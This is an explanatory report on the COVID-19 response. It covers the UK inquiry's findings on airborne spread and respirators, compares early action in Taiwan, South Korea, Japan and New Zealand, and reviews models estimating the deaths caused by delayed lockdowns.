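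Hallett's first recommendation in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems in the 4 nations* is that the UK government should have a replacement body ready before the next pandemic. The body would include experts in transmission as well as clinicians, have a remit agreed in advance, and explain the reasons for its advice. Its guidance would have to cover all plausible routes of transmission "until sufficient evidence emerges to rule out specific routes". Had this rule applied in 2020, the cell would have needed evidence against airborne spread before leaving it out of routine precautions. The Department of Health and Social Care published its *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 3 report* on 14 September 2026.

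### The dispute over respirators

The agencies' defenders emphasised how little anyone knew at the start and pointed to WHO's guidance. A written submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) argued that this guidance was informative because a virus has the same modes of transmission in every country. It also argued that particle size was an unhelpful way to define risk, since airborne transmission depends on many environmental conditions.

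The point about particle size is partly right, and WHO later dropped the size boundary. But it also undermines the guidance, because if size does not separate dangerous particles from harmless ones, there was little basis for treating most of what patients breathed out as droplets that a surgical mask would stop.

Susan Hopkins, who became chief executive of UKHSA, told the inquiry that there was only weak evidence that FFP3 respirators protected staff better than surgical masks. She did not agree that accepting a risk of aerosols should automatically mean recommending respirators. How well respirators protect staff is a separate question from whether the virus is airborne. A respirator filters far better than a surgical mask in a laboratory, but staff on a ward may wear it badly, take it off during breaks or catch the virus at home, so a trial may find little difference.

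The next day, the inquiry's lead counsel challenged this defence, asking why the guidance had required respirators for some procedures throughout the pandemic if the evidence for them was so weak. Officials may have been rationing respirators for the tasks they thought most dangerous, but that would be an argument about supply, not about how well surgical masks worked.

Hallett did not settle the matter as campaigners had hoped. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, welcomed her caution about routes of transmission. But Tonkin (2026), in *'Almost superhuman' staff saved NHS from Covid disaster, inquiry finds*, reports that the BMA was disappointed that she found no conclusive evidence for giving staff FFP3 respirators. The BMA believes studies have shown these respirators to be significantly more protective.

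CATA's complaint was harsher. In *COVID-19 Inquiry Report Leaves UK Unprepared for Future Airborne Threats, Experts Warn*, a statement published by the British Occupational Hygiene Society, the alliance called the report of little practical use and its call for more research indefensible. It pointed out that the health service already used FFP3 respirators against other airborne diseases, and that nobody had produced credible evidence that surgical masks protected staff equally well. The statement also reported suspicions that government lawyers had influenced the finding because of pending lawsuits, but gave no direct evidence.

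A few weeks later, CATA (2026) was more positive. In a final letter to members, Jones listed what he saw as considerable wins, including severe criticism of the IPC Cell and a finding that the airborne route was dominant. The inquiry's published summary makes a weaker claim, that the virus "also" spreads through the air. The Greater Manchester Hazards Centre wants Parliament to go further than the recommendations and legally require fit-tested respirators and minimum ventilation standards.

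The campaigners are right that failing to prove respirators work better on a ward does not show that surgical masks work as well. Chapin had made a similar mistake about airborne infection. But respirators are uncomfortable, need individual fitting and were in short supply, so an official could accept that the virus was airborne and still doubt that every member of staff should wear one for a whole shift.

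### Weighing the explanations

Uncertainty explains some of the early caution. Investigators can rarely tell how a particular person was infected, and the choir and restaurant studies appeared only after WHO had taken its position. But that uncertainty justified telling the public that nobody yet knew whether the virus was airborne, not stating as fact that it wasn't or calling the opposite view misinformation.

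Shortages explain the guidance for hospitals better than the advice to the public. In spring 2020, an agency that declared the virus airborne might have created a demand for respirators and isolation rooms that no health service could meet. But if shortages had been the main reason, officials should have quickly recommended opening windows, which requires no respirators, and changed the hospital guidance as supplies recovered. WHO did not promote ventilation until November. Money may have mattered more broadly, because improving the air in public buildings costs governments more than telling people to wash their hands.

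Health authorities may have corrected themselves so quietly to protect their professional standing. WHO had publicly committed itself to a position, and an adviser to one national government privately said that officials needed an approach that would let them "save face". Jimenez and colleagues compare this with the sanitary reformers of Victorian London, who built sewers that emptied into the Thames and then resisted the idea that cholera spread through water. The evidence for this motive in 2020 is mostly anecdotal. The motive also cannot explain the original mistake, because officials did not yet have a position to protect.

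The inherited doctrine best explains that first step. It explains why agencies in different countries made the same assumption, and why a size boundary that Wells had contradicted in 1934 was still in use. But the doctrine was not universal. Some Chinese announcements described airborne spread in February 2020, and Japanese investigators were soon warning people about crowded, poorly ventilated rooms.

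Narrow expertise helps explain why the doctrine lasted. A page from the CDC's occupational medicine branch gave roughly the right boundary between droplets and aerosols, while other parts of the agency used the wrong one. Many infection-control specialists worked in modern hospitals with good ventilation, where airborne infection was less likely to be noticed. The people who understood aerosols were mostly engineers, physicists and workplace safety specialists, and health authorities had given them little part in writing the guidance. In its closing statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a nursing organisation asked for aerosol scientists and occupational hygienists to take part in future, partly to avoid groupthink.

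"Naivety" therefore describes the authorities' position in March 2020 better than the one they held a year later. At first they responded to the new virus using an old assumption that few people in their profession questioned. After the open letter in July, they knew that a large group of scientists disputed the assumption and why, so the rest of the delay had more to do with whom they trusted and what they stood to lose by changing their position.

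## Which governments adapted faster, and does experience explain it?

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and New Zealand each did something in early 2020 that most Western governments did late or not at all. Taiwan quarantined travellers who felt well, South Korea tested on a large scale, Japan looked for places where one person had infected many, and New Zealand set out to eliminate the virus. Taiwan had fought SARS and South Korea had fought MERS, but Japan and New Zealand had almost no experience of either disease, so experience explains only part of the difference. Where it helped, it mainly made officials pay attention early and left them with useful laws, laboratories and routines, but it did not reliably give them correct beliefs about the new virus.

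Officials and advisers who took part in these responses wrote much of the detailed record, so it may understate what went wrong.

### Taiwan quarantined people who felt well

In 2003 Taiwan had 346 cases of SARS and 37 deaths. On 31 December 2019, the day the Wuhan pneumonias became public, Taiwan's disease agency began health checks aboard flights from the city. *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* (Lin, Braund and colleagues, 2020) describes the first 50 days of the response.

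From 5 January, staff screened for 26 viruses in recent arrivals from Wuhan who had a fever or respiratory symptoms, according to *Tourism under the Early Phase of COVID-19 in Four APEC Economies*. *Effectiveness of Epidemic Preventive Policies and Hospital Strategies in Combating COVID-19 Outbreak* records that two Taiwanese experts also visited Wuhan early that month. On 15 January the agency put the new disease in the same legal category as MERS and Ebola. Doctors then had to report suspected cases within 24 hours, and the government could order people into quarantine.

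Taiwan's first case was a 55-year-old woman who arrived from Wuhan on 20 January with a fever and cough. Airport staff noticed her symptoms and sent her straight to hospital. Taiwan confirmed her infection the next day, the same day the United States announced its first case.

Symptom checks at airports miss many infected travellers, so they cannot explain Taiwan's success by themselves. Quarantine dealt more directly with spread by people without symptoms. From 24 January, people arriving from Wuhan and the surrounding province had to stay at home for 14 days, as did close contacts of confirmed cases. On 7 February the government extended home quarantine to all residents returning from mainland China and barred most foreigners who had recently been there, according to *A pre-symptomatic incubation model for precision strategies of screening, quarantine, and isolation*. Local officials telephoned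 people in quarantine every day, and the authorities used phone location data to check that they stayed at home. Local governments also arranged meals for people living alone.

Taiwan quarantined exposed people whether or not they were ill, so it didn't need to know how often people without symptoms spread the virus.

Taiwan also checked for cases its testing rules had missed. On 12 February the agency began searching national health insurance records for people with unexplained pneumonia or severe flu-like illness who had tested negative for influenza. It identified 113 patients, one of whom tested positive on 15 February and died that evening. Contact tracers then found that three of the patient's relatives were infected, a brother with no symptoms and two others with mild symptoms.

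One of the 113 patients tested positive, and the CDC's testing criteria at the time could easily have missed that patient. By 18 February Taiwan had confirmed 22 cases, only five of them infected locally.

Many people already owned masks and wore them even though the agency advised that healthy people needed them only in hospitals or crowded, enclosed places. Lin and colleagues trace this habit to SARS. The government suspended mask exports at the end of January and rationed supplies through residents' health insurance cards.

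Taiwan had reported seven deaths by 6 September 2020 and never imposed a national lockdown, according to *The Use of Digital Tools to Mitigate the COVID-19 Pandemic*.

### South Korea prepared for a disease it could not name

In 2015 a single traveller with MERS set off an outbreak in South Korean hospitals that infected 186 people and killed 36. *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* (Lee, 2020) describes harsh criticism of the government's slow response and the large changes that followed. The government raised its budget for infectious diseases and quarantine from $58 million to $135 million and gave the national disease agency more authority.

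Testing had been one of the weak points. Park, Kim and Lee, who work for the agency, recall in *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (2025) that it did all MERS testing itself until late May 2015. Forty hospitals started testing too on 6 June, around the time cases began to fall. No approved test kits existed, and it took time to decide which research products were safe to use. South Korea then created an emergency approval system for tests, which it first used for the Zika virus in 2016.

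*Biodefense and emergency use authorization* summarises another lesson from the health ministry's review of the outbreak. Tracing, isolation and quarantine had ended the outbreak without any new medical technology. Tracing depended on rapid tests, because a patient diagnosed late could infect many others.

The agency also prepared for diseases it could not identify in advance. Kim, Kang and colleagues, in *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency*, describe guidelines from 2018 and 2019 for outbreaks of unknown cause. These sorted diseases into five groups by symptoms, such as respiratory or haemorrhagic, and set out which tests to run for each. The guidelines started from a patient with an undiagnosed illness, whereas the UK's planners had started from a named disease and estimated how many people it would affect.

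On 17 December 2019 the agency rehearsed its response to an unknown disease. In the scenario, a South Korean family caught pneumonia on a trip to China and the infection spread to colleagues and medical staff, according to The Japan Times (2020). The timing was lucky, but the organisers chose a novel coronavirus because of their experience with MERS. Participants concluded that they needed a test that could detect any coronavirus.

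South Korea had a test for coronaviruses ready in early January. It copied a stretch of genetic material that coronaviruses share, and laboratory staff then read the sequence to see which virus it came from. This let them look for a new coronavirus before anyone had published its genome. Of the first 11 suspected patients, seven had influenza or another known virus, three had no identifiable infection and one had SARS-CoV-2. The country confirmed that case on 20 January.

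By 24 January all 18 regional public laboratories could run the test. Four days later, with four confirmed cases in the country, the agency invited companies to submit test kits. The first received emergency approval on 4 February, and 47 medical institutions began testing on 7 February. Reaching the same stage took about 10 days for COVID-19, compared with about 60 for Zika. The two tests used the same technique and officials could reuse the procedures, so Park and colleagues caution that a wholly unfamiliar pathogen might take longer.

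The agency also guarded against the kind of error that had disabled the CDC's first kits. It compared each company's test with its own and sent artificial samples to laboratories to check their results.

These preparations did not prevent a large outbreak. On 18 February the country's 31st known patient turned out to belong to the Shincheonji Church in Daegu, and two days later officials began testing about 9,000 of its members there. Daily cases passed 800 in late February. But *Tackling COVID-19* reports only 78 new cases on 30 March, a drop South Korea achieved without long lockdowns. By 9 March the country could perform about 20,000 tests a day, and by the end of June it had carried out almost 2.5 million, or about 192 for every case found.

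Some South Korean experts were less impressed with their government's preparation. *COVID-19 in South Korea* reports that the government had not built the specialist infectious disease hospitals experts wanted, and that the disease agency was still part of the health ministry. Some also thought the government should have barred travellers from China early on, as Taiwan did.

The UK could have learned from the same outbreak without suffering it. Participants in Exercise Alice agreed on a briefing about South Korea's response, but officials never wrote it.

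### Japan looked for clusters

Japan had no SARS cases in 2003, by WHO's final count. Its distinctive response came from studying COVID-19 outbreaks as they happened.

In February 2020 Japan's government set up an advisory panel, the Expert Meeting, with ten members from fields including virology, public health, law and medical sociology. Saito, Muto and colleagues (2021), some of whom were on the panel, say in *Proactive Engagement of the Expert Meeting in Managing the Early Phase* that it at first commented only on matters the government raised. Later that month, while the health ministry was busy with evacuation flights from Wuhan and the *Diamond Princess*, the members decided to propose measures themselves. They also got permission to publish their views directly.

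On 24 February, Japan's expert panel warned about gatherings where people talk face to face at close range, because one infected person could infect many others there. Japanese tracers therefore looked for the source of a patient's infection (backward tracing) as well as the patient's contacts.

An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose that out of 100 infected people, 90 infect nobody and the other ten infect ten people each, an average of one new infection per person. A tracer who looks forward from a random one of the 100 has a 90% chance of finding nobody. Tracing backward from any of the new cases always leads to one of the ten people who infected others, and the tracer can then look for the nine others that person infected.

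Backward tracing also showed which places were dangerous. Investigators estimated from early clusters in gyms, restaurants, hospitals and music venues that the odds of transmission were 19 times higher in closed environments than in well-ventilated ones, according to *COVID-19 in Japan, January–March 2020*. The exact figure is doubtful because it was a rapid estimate based only on the clusters they had found, but the advice depended only on closed rooms being much more dangerous.

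After its meeting on 9 March, the Japanese panel advised people to avoid the "3Cs": closed spaces with poor ventilation, crowded places and close-contact settings. Nineteen days later, WHO declared that the virus was not airborne. The panel could see where outbreaks happened and tell people to avoid those places without resolving the dispute over droplets and aerosols.

Cluster tracing was not enough to stop the first wave. The government declared a state of emergency in seven prefectures on 7 April, extended it to the whole country on 16 April and lifted it entirely on 25 May. It relied on requests and had few ways to enforce them. Clusters also occurred in places that people could not easily avoid. *Clusters of Coronavirus Disease in Communities, Japan, January–April 2020* found that hospitals and care homes were the main sites, some with over 100 cases.

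Fewer than 2% of people in Japan had had a confirmed infection by the end of 2021, according to *Identifying High-Risk Events for COVID-19 Transmission*. Japan's deaths were very low by Western standards but high compared with Taiwan's, as *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* points out.

Saito and colleagues concede that the panel may have taken over too much of the government's role. But politicians did not always consult it. In late February, the prime minister did not seek the panel's advice before asking schools to close.

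### New Zealand changed its aim

New Zealand and the UK both began with plans for influenza. New Zealand's plan included early phases called "keep it out" and "stamp it out", whereas the UK's planners had thought containment almost certainly impossible. According to The Spinoff, a news site, New Zealand's Royal Commission of Inquiry found that the country's 2017 plan was useful in these phases but was not designed to adapt as the response changed. The Office of the Auditor-General also found that officials had acted early and that the plan had "limited applicability".

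The change in March 2020 was therefore less abrupt than it may seem, because the government kept the plan's opening measures. It dropped the assumption that the country would then have to manage an epidemic. The government closed the border to most foreigners on 19 March and began a strict national lockdown on 25 March. By 8 June the country had no known active cases, and the government lifted almost all restrictions except those at the border.

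The commission described New Zealand's excess mortality from 2020 to early 2023 as negative, meaning that fewer people died than statisticians would have expected from earlier years. *New Zealand COVID-19 inquiry endorses abandonment of elimination strategy* (Peters, 2024) quotes this finding, though the article is otherwise hostile to the commission.

New Zealand adapted well at first because its leaders chose a different goal while there was still time to reach it, not because the country was well prepared. 1News' *First phase of Royal Commission report into Covid-19 response released* (2024) reports that the commission found only "pockets" of preparedness.

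### Does the memory of SARS explain the difference?

*Combating the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ru, Yang and Zou, 2020) tests the effect of experience most directly, by comparing countries. It argues that SARS left an "imprint" on the countries it reached, which made people and governments there react faster to a similar virus.

One measure of public attention is Google search data from 20 to 31 January 2020, which cover 178 countries and territories. Google scores the popularity of a search term in each place on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score for "SARS" was 2.6. Places that had had SARS cases scored about 5.8 points higher than others after adjustment for wealth, population, current COVID-19 cases and trade with China. Places with SARS deaths scored about 14 points higher. Searches for "coronavirus" followed the same pattern.

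This is fairly good evidence that past experience affected attention, because few of these places were in obvious danger yet. Only 25 of the 178 had a confirmed COVID-19 case by the end of January. The differences also remained when the team left out Asia.

For government action, Ru and colleagues used a survival model, a type of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Each of 142 countries entered the analysis on the day of its first confirmed case and left it when the government adopted a given measure in its strictest form, such as closing every school. The model gives the chance that a government acts on day t, if it has not already done so, as

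h(t) = h₀(t) × exp[β₁ ln(1 + C) + β₂ S ln(1 + C) + β₃ S + other factors].

C is the number of confirmed cases so far, and S is 1 if the country had SARS deaths and 0 otherwise. β₁ measures how strongly governments react to rising cases in countries without SARS deaths, and β₂ is the additional reaction in countries that had them.

For school closures, β₁ is 0.602 and β₂ is 0.738. In a country without SARS deaths, a tenfold rise in cases multiplies the daily chance of closing schools by 10^0.602, or about 4. In a country with SARS deaths, the exponent is β₁ + β₂ = 1.340, and the factor is about 22. The same calculation for all six measures gives these factors.

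| Measure | Without SARS deaths | With SARS deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Closing all schools | 4.0 | 22 |
| Closing workplaces | 2.1 | 21 |
| Cancelling public events | 5.4 | 11 |
| Restricting gatherings | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Restricting movement within the country | 2.5 | 11 |
| Controlling international travel | 1.6 | 5.8 |

These factors describe how sharply governments responded to rising cases. They can't be converted into days gained without β₃, the difference between the two groups at the start, which the results table omits.

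The model also leaves out much of what distinguished the early adapters. It measures time from the first confirmed case, so it excludes the three weeks Taiwan spent preparing for one. It counts only the strictest version of each measure, which Taiwan and South Korea tried to avoid through testing, tracing and quarantine.

The group with SARS deaths is also small and varied. The study excludes mainland China, which leaves ten places. By WHO's count, the only ones outside Asia were Canada, France and South Africa, and the last two had one death each. One death in 2003 is unlikely to have affected France as much as 299 deaths affected Hong Kong. The study counts South Korea as a country without SARS deaths, although its experience of MERS shaped its response.

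Finally, the team compared outcomes between 11 March and 11 May 2020. Countries with SARS deaths had substantially fewer confirmed cases per head and a lower death rate among those cases. The team rightly calls this evidence only suggestive, because the comparison does not adjust for testing, age or any other difference between countries. In the 2021 *Management Science* version, Ru and colleagues add that people in countries with SARS experience followed distancing rules more closely, so part of the benefit may have come from the public and not from faster governments.

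Vietnam fits the theory that experience helped governments adapt faster well. It had five SARS deaths, and it responded to COVID-19 with early border measures and nationwide contact tracing. *Lessons for future outbreaks from successful contact tracing systems in Asia* describes how Vietnamese law ranked diseases by danger and set the response to each. Vietnam reported no COVID-19 deaths until the end of July 2020. Hong Kong residents quickly put on masks, and the city also had few deaths in the first year.

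### Where experience failed, or was missing

China is the most obvious problem for the theory. SARS infected over 5,000 people there, killed nearly 350, and prompted a reform of emergency management, as SMU City Perspectives describes. Yet three weeks passed between the first urgent notices to Wuhan's hospitals and official confirmation that the virus spread between people. Ru and colleagues excluded mainland China for sound reasons, since Google is banned there and the outbreak was already under way, but their result therefore applies only to countries that were warned from elsewhere. China had to recognise the threat without a warning, and its officials may also have had reasons to keep quiet.

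Singapore, which had lost 33 people to SARS, recognised COVID-19 early and traced contacts carefully from the beginning. But officials missed where the virus could spread fastest, and in April 2020 it spread rapidly through the crowded dormitories where many of the country's migrant workers lived. SARS had spread largely in hospitals, so experience of it gave officials less reason to worry about dormitories.

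Japan and New Zealand pose the opposite problem, because they adapted with little or no SARS experience. Japan may have learned partly from its neighbours. Lin and colleagues note that after 2003, people in Japan and Taiwan began wearing masks in crowded places and during influenza season. New Zealand did not find its first case until the end of February, so it had time to watch the epidemic elsewhere.

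Experience of SARS could just as easily have misled governments, as it had led many Western officials to doubt that people without symptoms could spread the new virus. Taiwan had far more experience of SARS and did better, probably because that experience had left it less with beliefs about symptoms than with airport staff, quarantine powers, hospital routines and a cautious public. These were useful against either virus.

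Taiwan's old defence against SARS, quarantining everyone exposed, could also stop COVID-19. Isolating only the sick had worked against SARS but did not work against the new virus. Experience with SARS therefore helped governments more if they had learned to take the disease seriously than if they had learned that only sick people spread it.

Experience may also fade. South Korea's experience with MERS was less than five years old in 2020, and *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* cites a poll in which more people reported following health measures than during MERS. But the age of the experience cannot be decisive, because Taiwan's was almost 17 years old. Taiwan had preserved it by leaving the thermometers, laws and procedures in place.

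### Why preparedness scores predicted so little

A country's measured capacity might be a better guide than its experience. The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, scores countries on prevention, detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms and vulnerability to biological threats. It ranked the United States first and the UK second.

In early tests, the index predicted COVID-19 deaths poorly. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' deaths per million up to July 2020 with their scores on the index and on a separate set of expert evaluations. The correlation was 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the evaluations, so countries with better scores tended to report slightly more deaths. The relationship was weak, since a correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between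 countries (0.31² ≈ 0.10). Most other published tests also concluded that the index had failed, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

Under-reporting may explain some of this. Suppose two countries each lose 500 people per million to COVID-19, but one records 90% of the deaths and the other 30%. The first reports 450 deaths per million and the second 150, so the country with better records seems to have three times the death rate. Age also matters, because COVID-19 is much more dangerous to old people, and countries that score well tend to be rich and have older populations.

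*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) adjusted for both and held national income constant. The table shows how the estimated death rate 300 days after a country's first case changes with each 10% increase in that country's score.

| Measure of deaths | Death rate per 10% higher score |
|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 3% higher |
| After correcting for missing data | 7% lower |
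| After also correcting for age | 10% lower |

The interval for the last estimate runs from no effect to a reduction of about 19%. At 100 days the link was stronger, with deaths 16% lower (interval 5% to 25%). This suggests that preparedness did help, perhaps most at the beginning. But the correction depends on estimates of unrecorded deaths, which are likely to be least certain in the countries where they matter most.

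The answer can also change depending on when deaths are counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked only at the UK and the larger countries of the European Union, where records are more comparable. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per head (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths (−0.55). The virus may have reached the better-prepared countries first, or their advantages may have become useful only later, for instance when vaccines arrived.

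These defences rebut the claim that preparation was useless or harmful, but they do not explain why the index's two top-ranked countries did so much worse than Japan, which has an older population and also records its deaths well. It is much easier to score whether a country has laboratories and a plan than whether the plan's assumptions are true or whether leaders will use the laboratories in time.

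Preparedness scores also leave out much of what makes people cooperate. A large analysis in *The Lancet* in 2022 found that trust in government and between people was more closely associated with low infection rates than preparedness scores were. This makes sense because few governments could enforce measures such as home quarantine on everyone. But the effect of trust is hard to separate from that of honest and competent government, which may both earn trust and control epidemics better.

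### Islands, state capacity and luck

Taiwan, Japan and New Zealand are islands, and South Korea's only land border is closed to ordinary travel. Governments with few points of entry can screen and quarantine arrivals more easily. Tony Blakely, an epidemiologist who chaired the first phase of New Zealand's Royal Commission, told a Science Media Centre briefing that the country's distance from others gave it more options.

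However, being an island was neither necessary nor sufficient for containing the virus early. Vietnam kept its early outbreaks small despite its long land border with China. The UK is an island but did not try to close its border to the virus in early 2020, and being an island helps little if planners believe that border measures cannot work.

State capacity is harder to separate from experience. Taiwan could search for missed cases because its health insurance covered over 99% of the population and clinics submitted their records within 24 hours. Officials could also combine those records with travel data. South Korea could approve several tests quickly because its biotechnology industry could already make them. SARS and MERS led both governments to build more of this capacity, but both already had some, and a poorer country with the same experience could not have done as much.

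Taiwan and the United States confirmed their first cases on the same day, so early warning does not explain the difference between them. Forecasters had expected Taiwan to import more cases than almost anywhere else outside China. But the first confirmed case may not be the first infection, and a country that receives many undetected infections in February will find the virus harder to control in March than one that receives few. New Zealand benefited from being far away and from the virus arriving late.

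Culture probably contributed as well. *COVID-19 in Japan, January–March 2020* mentions bowing instead of shaking hands, and social pressure to follow official requests. These factors overlap so much that comparing a few East Asian countries with a few Western ones cannot show how much each contributed. The evidence is more convincing when it traces a particular action to a particular lesson. For example, South Korea's government created its emergency approval system to correct a failure during MERS, then used it in February 2020.

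### How the early adapters fared later

Early success gave these governments time to vaccinate before most people were infected, and some used it better than others. Hong Kong had kept the virus under control for two years when the highly contagious omicron variant arrived in early 2022. Many of its oldest residents were still unvaccinated, and thousands died within a few months. Taiwan and South Korea also had their largest epidemics in 2022, but by then they had vaccinated most of their people.

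Vietnam's first-year methods stopped working sooner. In 2021 the delta variant caused a large outbreak centred on Ho Chi Minh City before most residents had been vaccinated, and tens of thousands of people died.

New Zealand pursued elimination for almost two years. The New Zealand Royal Commission of Inquiry (2026) found that the strategy became much harder to sustain as more transmissible variants arrived and people tired of restrictions. By then the government needed another plan, and RNZ (2026), the country's public broadcaster, reports the commission's view that officials should have been working on fuller strategies much earlier.

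The Public Health Communication Centre, a New Zealand research group, still argues that the evidence favours elimination for any future pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19, and that the strategy allowed lighter restrictions on average than suppression would have. The commission agreed that early elimination had saved lives, but criticised the government for having no plan for what would follow. New Zealand had recognised in March 2020 that its influenza plan no longer suited the virus, but it was slower to recognise when its successful elimination strategy had also become unsuitable.

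## How much did the delay cost?

The early adapters differed from the UK and the United States in so many other ways that comparing countries cannot isolate the effect of delay. Modellers have instead compared a country with a simulated version of itself that acted sooner. Their estimates suggest that acting one week earlier would have roughly halved first-wave deaths in England and the United States. The exact numbers are much less certain, and they cover only the harm from acting late, not the harm from choosing measures that did not suit the virus.

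### The arithmetic of growth

If infections double every three days, a week multiplies them by

2^(7/3) ≈ 5,

and two weeks multiply them by about 25. A government that waits a week therefore starts with an epidemic five times as large. If its measures work equally well, roughly five times as many people die.

England's recorded growth was a little slower. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) used cases confirmed from 3 March to 1 June 2020 among health workers and people with a clinical need for a test. It found three periods of growth, with each new period beginning some days after a policy change because infected people take time to fall ill and get tested.

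| Period | Daily growth factor | Effect over a week |
|---|---|---|
| Before any effect of distancing | 1.21 | Cases multiply by 3.8 |
| Under voluntary distancing | 1.06 | Cases multiply by 1.5 |
| Under lockdown | 0.96 | Cases fall by about a quarter |

Cases fell much more slowly during lockdown than they had risen before it. Arnold and colleagues estimate that if all the measures had started a week earlier, cases would have fallen to their 1 June level after 35 days of lockdown instead of 69, a difference of about five weeks.

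### How a counterfactual model works

A counterfactual model estimates what would have happened if one thing had been different. The model behind the UK inquiry's best-known figure comes from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They worked in three steps:

1. They simulated the epidemic in each of England's seven health service regions, with people of different ages passing from susceptible to infected, and then to recovery, hospital or death. Care homes had their own part of the model.
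2. They adjusted the rate of transmission until the simulation matched the recorded epidemic. The rate could change course only at the dates of key policy changes. The records included deaths, hospital admissions and antibody surveys of blood donors, so the fit did not depend only on the few people who could get a test in March.
3. They moved the March measures a week earlier, left everything else alone and ran the simulation again.

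The model fitted the real epidemic with a reproduction number that started at 2.8 and had fallen to 0.68 by the middle of the first lockdown. When the lockdown was moved a week earlier in the model, deaths up to 1 July fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400). Moving it a week later raised them to 132,800.

Arnold and colleagues skipped the first step and worked directly with the growth factors. Their main result is easy to check by hand. Acting a week earlier removes one week of growth at 1.21 a day, so the share of cases avoided is about

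1 − 1/1.21⁷ ≈ 0.74, or 74%.

The same calculation gives 93% for two weeks, and both figures match the results of their 100,000 simulations. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on how fast cases grew before the measures took effect, and on the assumption that the same measures would have worked just as well a week sooner.

### What the models found

*Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States* (Pei, Kandula and Shaman, 2020) bases its US estimate on reported infections and deaths, combined with data on people's movements. The US figures below come from the preprint, as quoted by Arnold and colleagues. *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions for containing the COVID-19 outbreak in China* (Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar estimate for mainland China.

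| Place and outcome | Source | One week earlier | Two weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China, cases by 29 February | Lai and colleagues | 66% fewer | 86% fewer |
| United States, reported deaths by 3 May | Pei and colleagues | 54% fewer | 89% fewer |
| England, confirmed cases by 1 June | Arnold and colleagues | 74% fewer | 93% fewer |
| England, deaths by 1 July | Knock and colleagues | 47% fewer | No estimate |

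*Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19 Due to a Late Implementation* estimates that an earlier lockdown in Italy would have prevented about 12,800 deaths, or 44%, and lowered the peak number of intensive care patients from 4,068 to 2,300.

The two English studies are closer than their headline totals. Arnold and colleagues estimated 34,000 fewer deaths by assuming that deaths everywhere would fall in proportion to confirmed cases. They doubted this assumption because care homes had a partly separate epidemic, which distancing would have done less to stop. They were more confident in their estimate of 21,000 fewer deaths in hospital. If earlier measures had saved nobody outside hospital, the total would be close to the 23,000 that Knock and colleagues estimated.

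This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the studies all assume that the same measures would have had the same effect earlier. They also provide little evidence about which measures mattered. In its review of the US preprint, *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, Johns Hopkins criticised the preprint for treating all the measures as one package, and thought the results applied mainly to densely populated cities. Lai and colleagues did separate the measures and, according to Johns Hopkins' *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, found that detecting and isolating cases quickly prevented the most infections, while travel restrictions came too late to make much difference to the total.

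### The "lost month" and the 23,000 deaths

In her November 2025 report on political decisions, Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month". The pace of the response did not change, even though scientific advisers already knew that the virus had left China and was causing far more serious illness there than official figures showed. The UK's four governments also knew that in the worst case up to 80% of the population would catch it, and it was becoming clear that the test and trace system could not cope with a pandemic.

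The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* blames the delay partly on misleading assurances from the health department and partly on a lack of tests, which hid how far the virus had spread. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought. Voluntary restrictions followed on 16 March and the lockdown a week later.

The report's executive summary stated that modelling had "established" that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. The percentage came from Knock and colleagues and from the evidence of one of them, Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London. The 23,000 is the difference between their figure of 48,600 deaths and their estimate of 25,600 with the earlier lockdown. Across their interval for that estimate, the difference ranges from about 10,000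 to 33,000.

In February 2026 the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation objected to this wording. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Humpherson (2026) told the inquiry that "established" overstated the figure's certainty. He had also confirmed with Ferguson that the model brought forward both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March, whereas the summary mentioned only the lockdown. The regulator did not question the inquiry's conclusions about timing.

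Connah replied for the inquiry the same day, in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, and accepted that "established" was too definitive. He pointed out that the main body of the report said only that an earlier lockdown "could have" prevented 23,000 deaths, and he promised stricter checks on future summaries. But he stood by the finding that locking down a week earlier would have saved many thousands of lives, which he said rested on all the evidence rather than on one model. He also said that the published paper had not made the assumption about voluntary measures clear, and that Ferguson's confirmation did not change the position.

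The 23,000 is an estimate for a government that acted a week earlier throughout, and the saving from an earlier lockdown alone would probably have been smaller. A lockdown on 16 March would have replaced a week of voluntary measures, during which cases multiplied by only 1.5 on Arnold and colleagues' figures. Removing that week would have lowered the peak by about a third. Introducing every measure a week earlier would have removed a week of unchecked growth and lowered the peak by about three-quarters.

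In the model's scenario, voluntary measures begin on 9 March, four days before it was clear how badly officials had underestimated the epidemic. Ministers could have acted that early only if they had been willing to do so as a precaution, or if the UK had spent February finding out how many people were infected.

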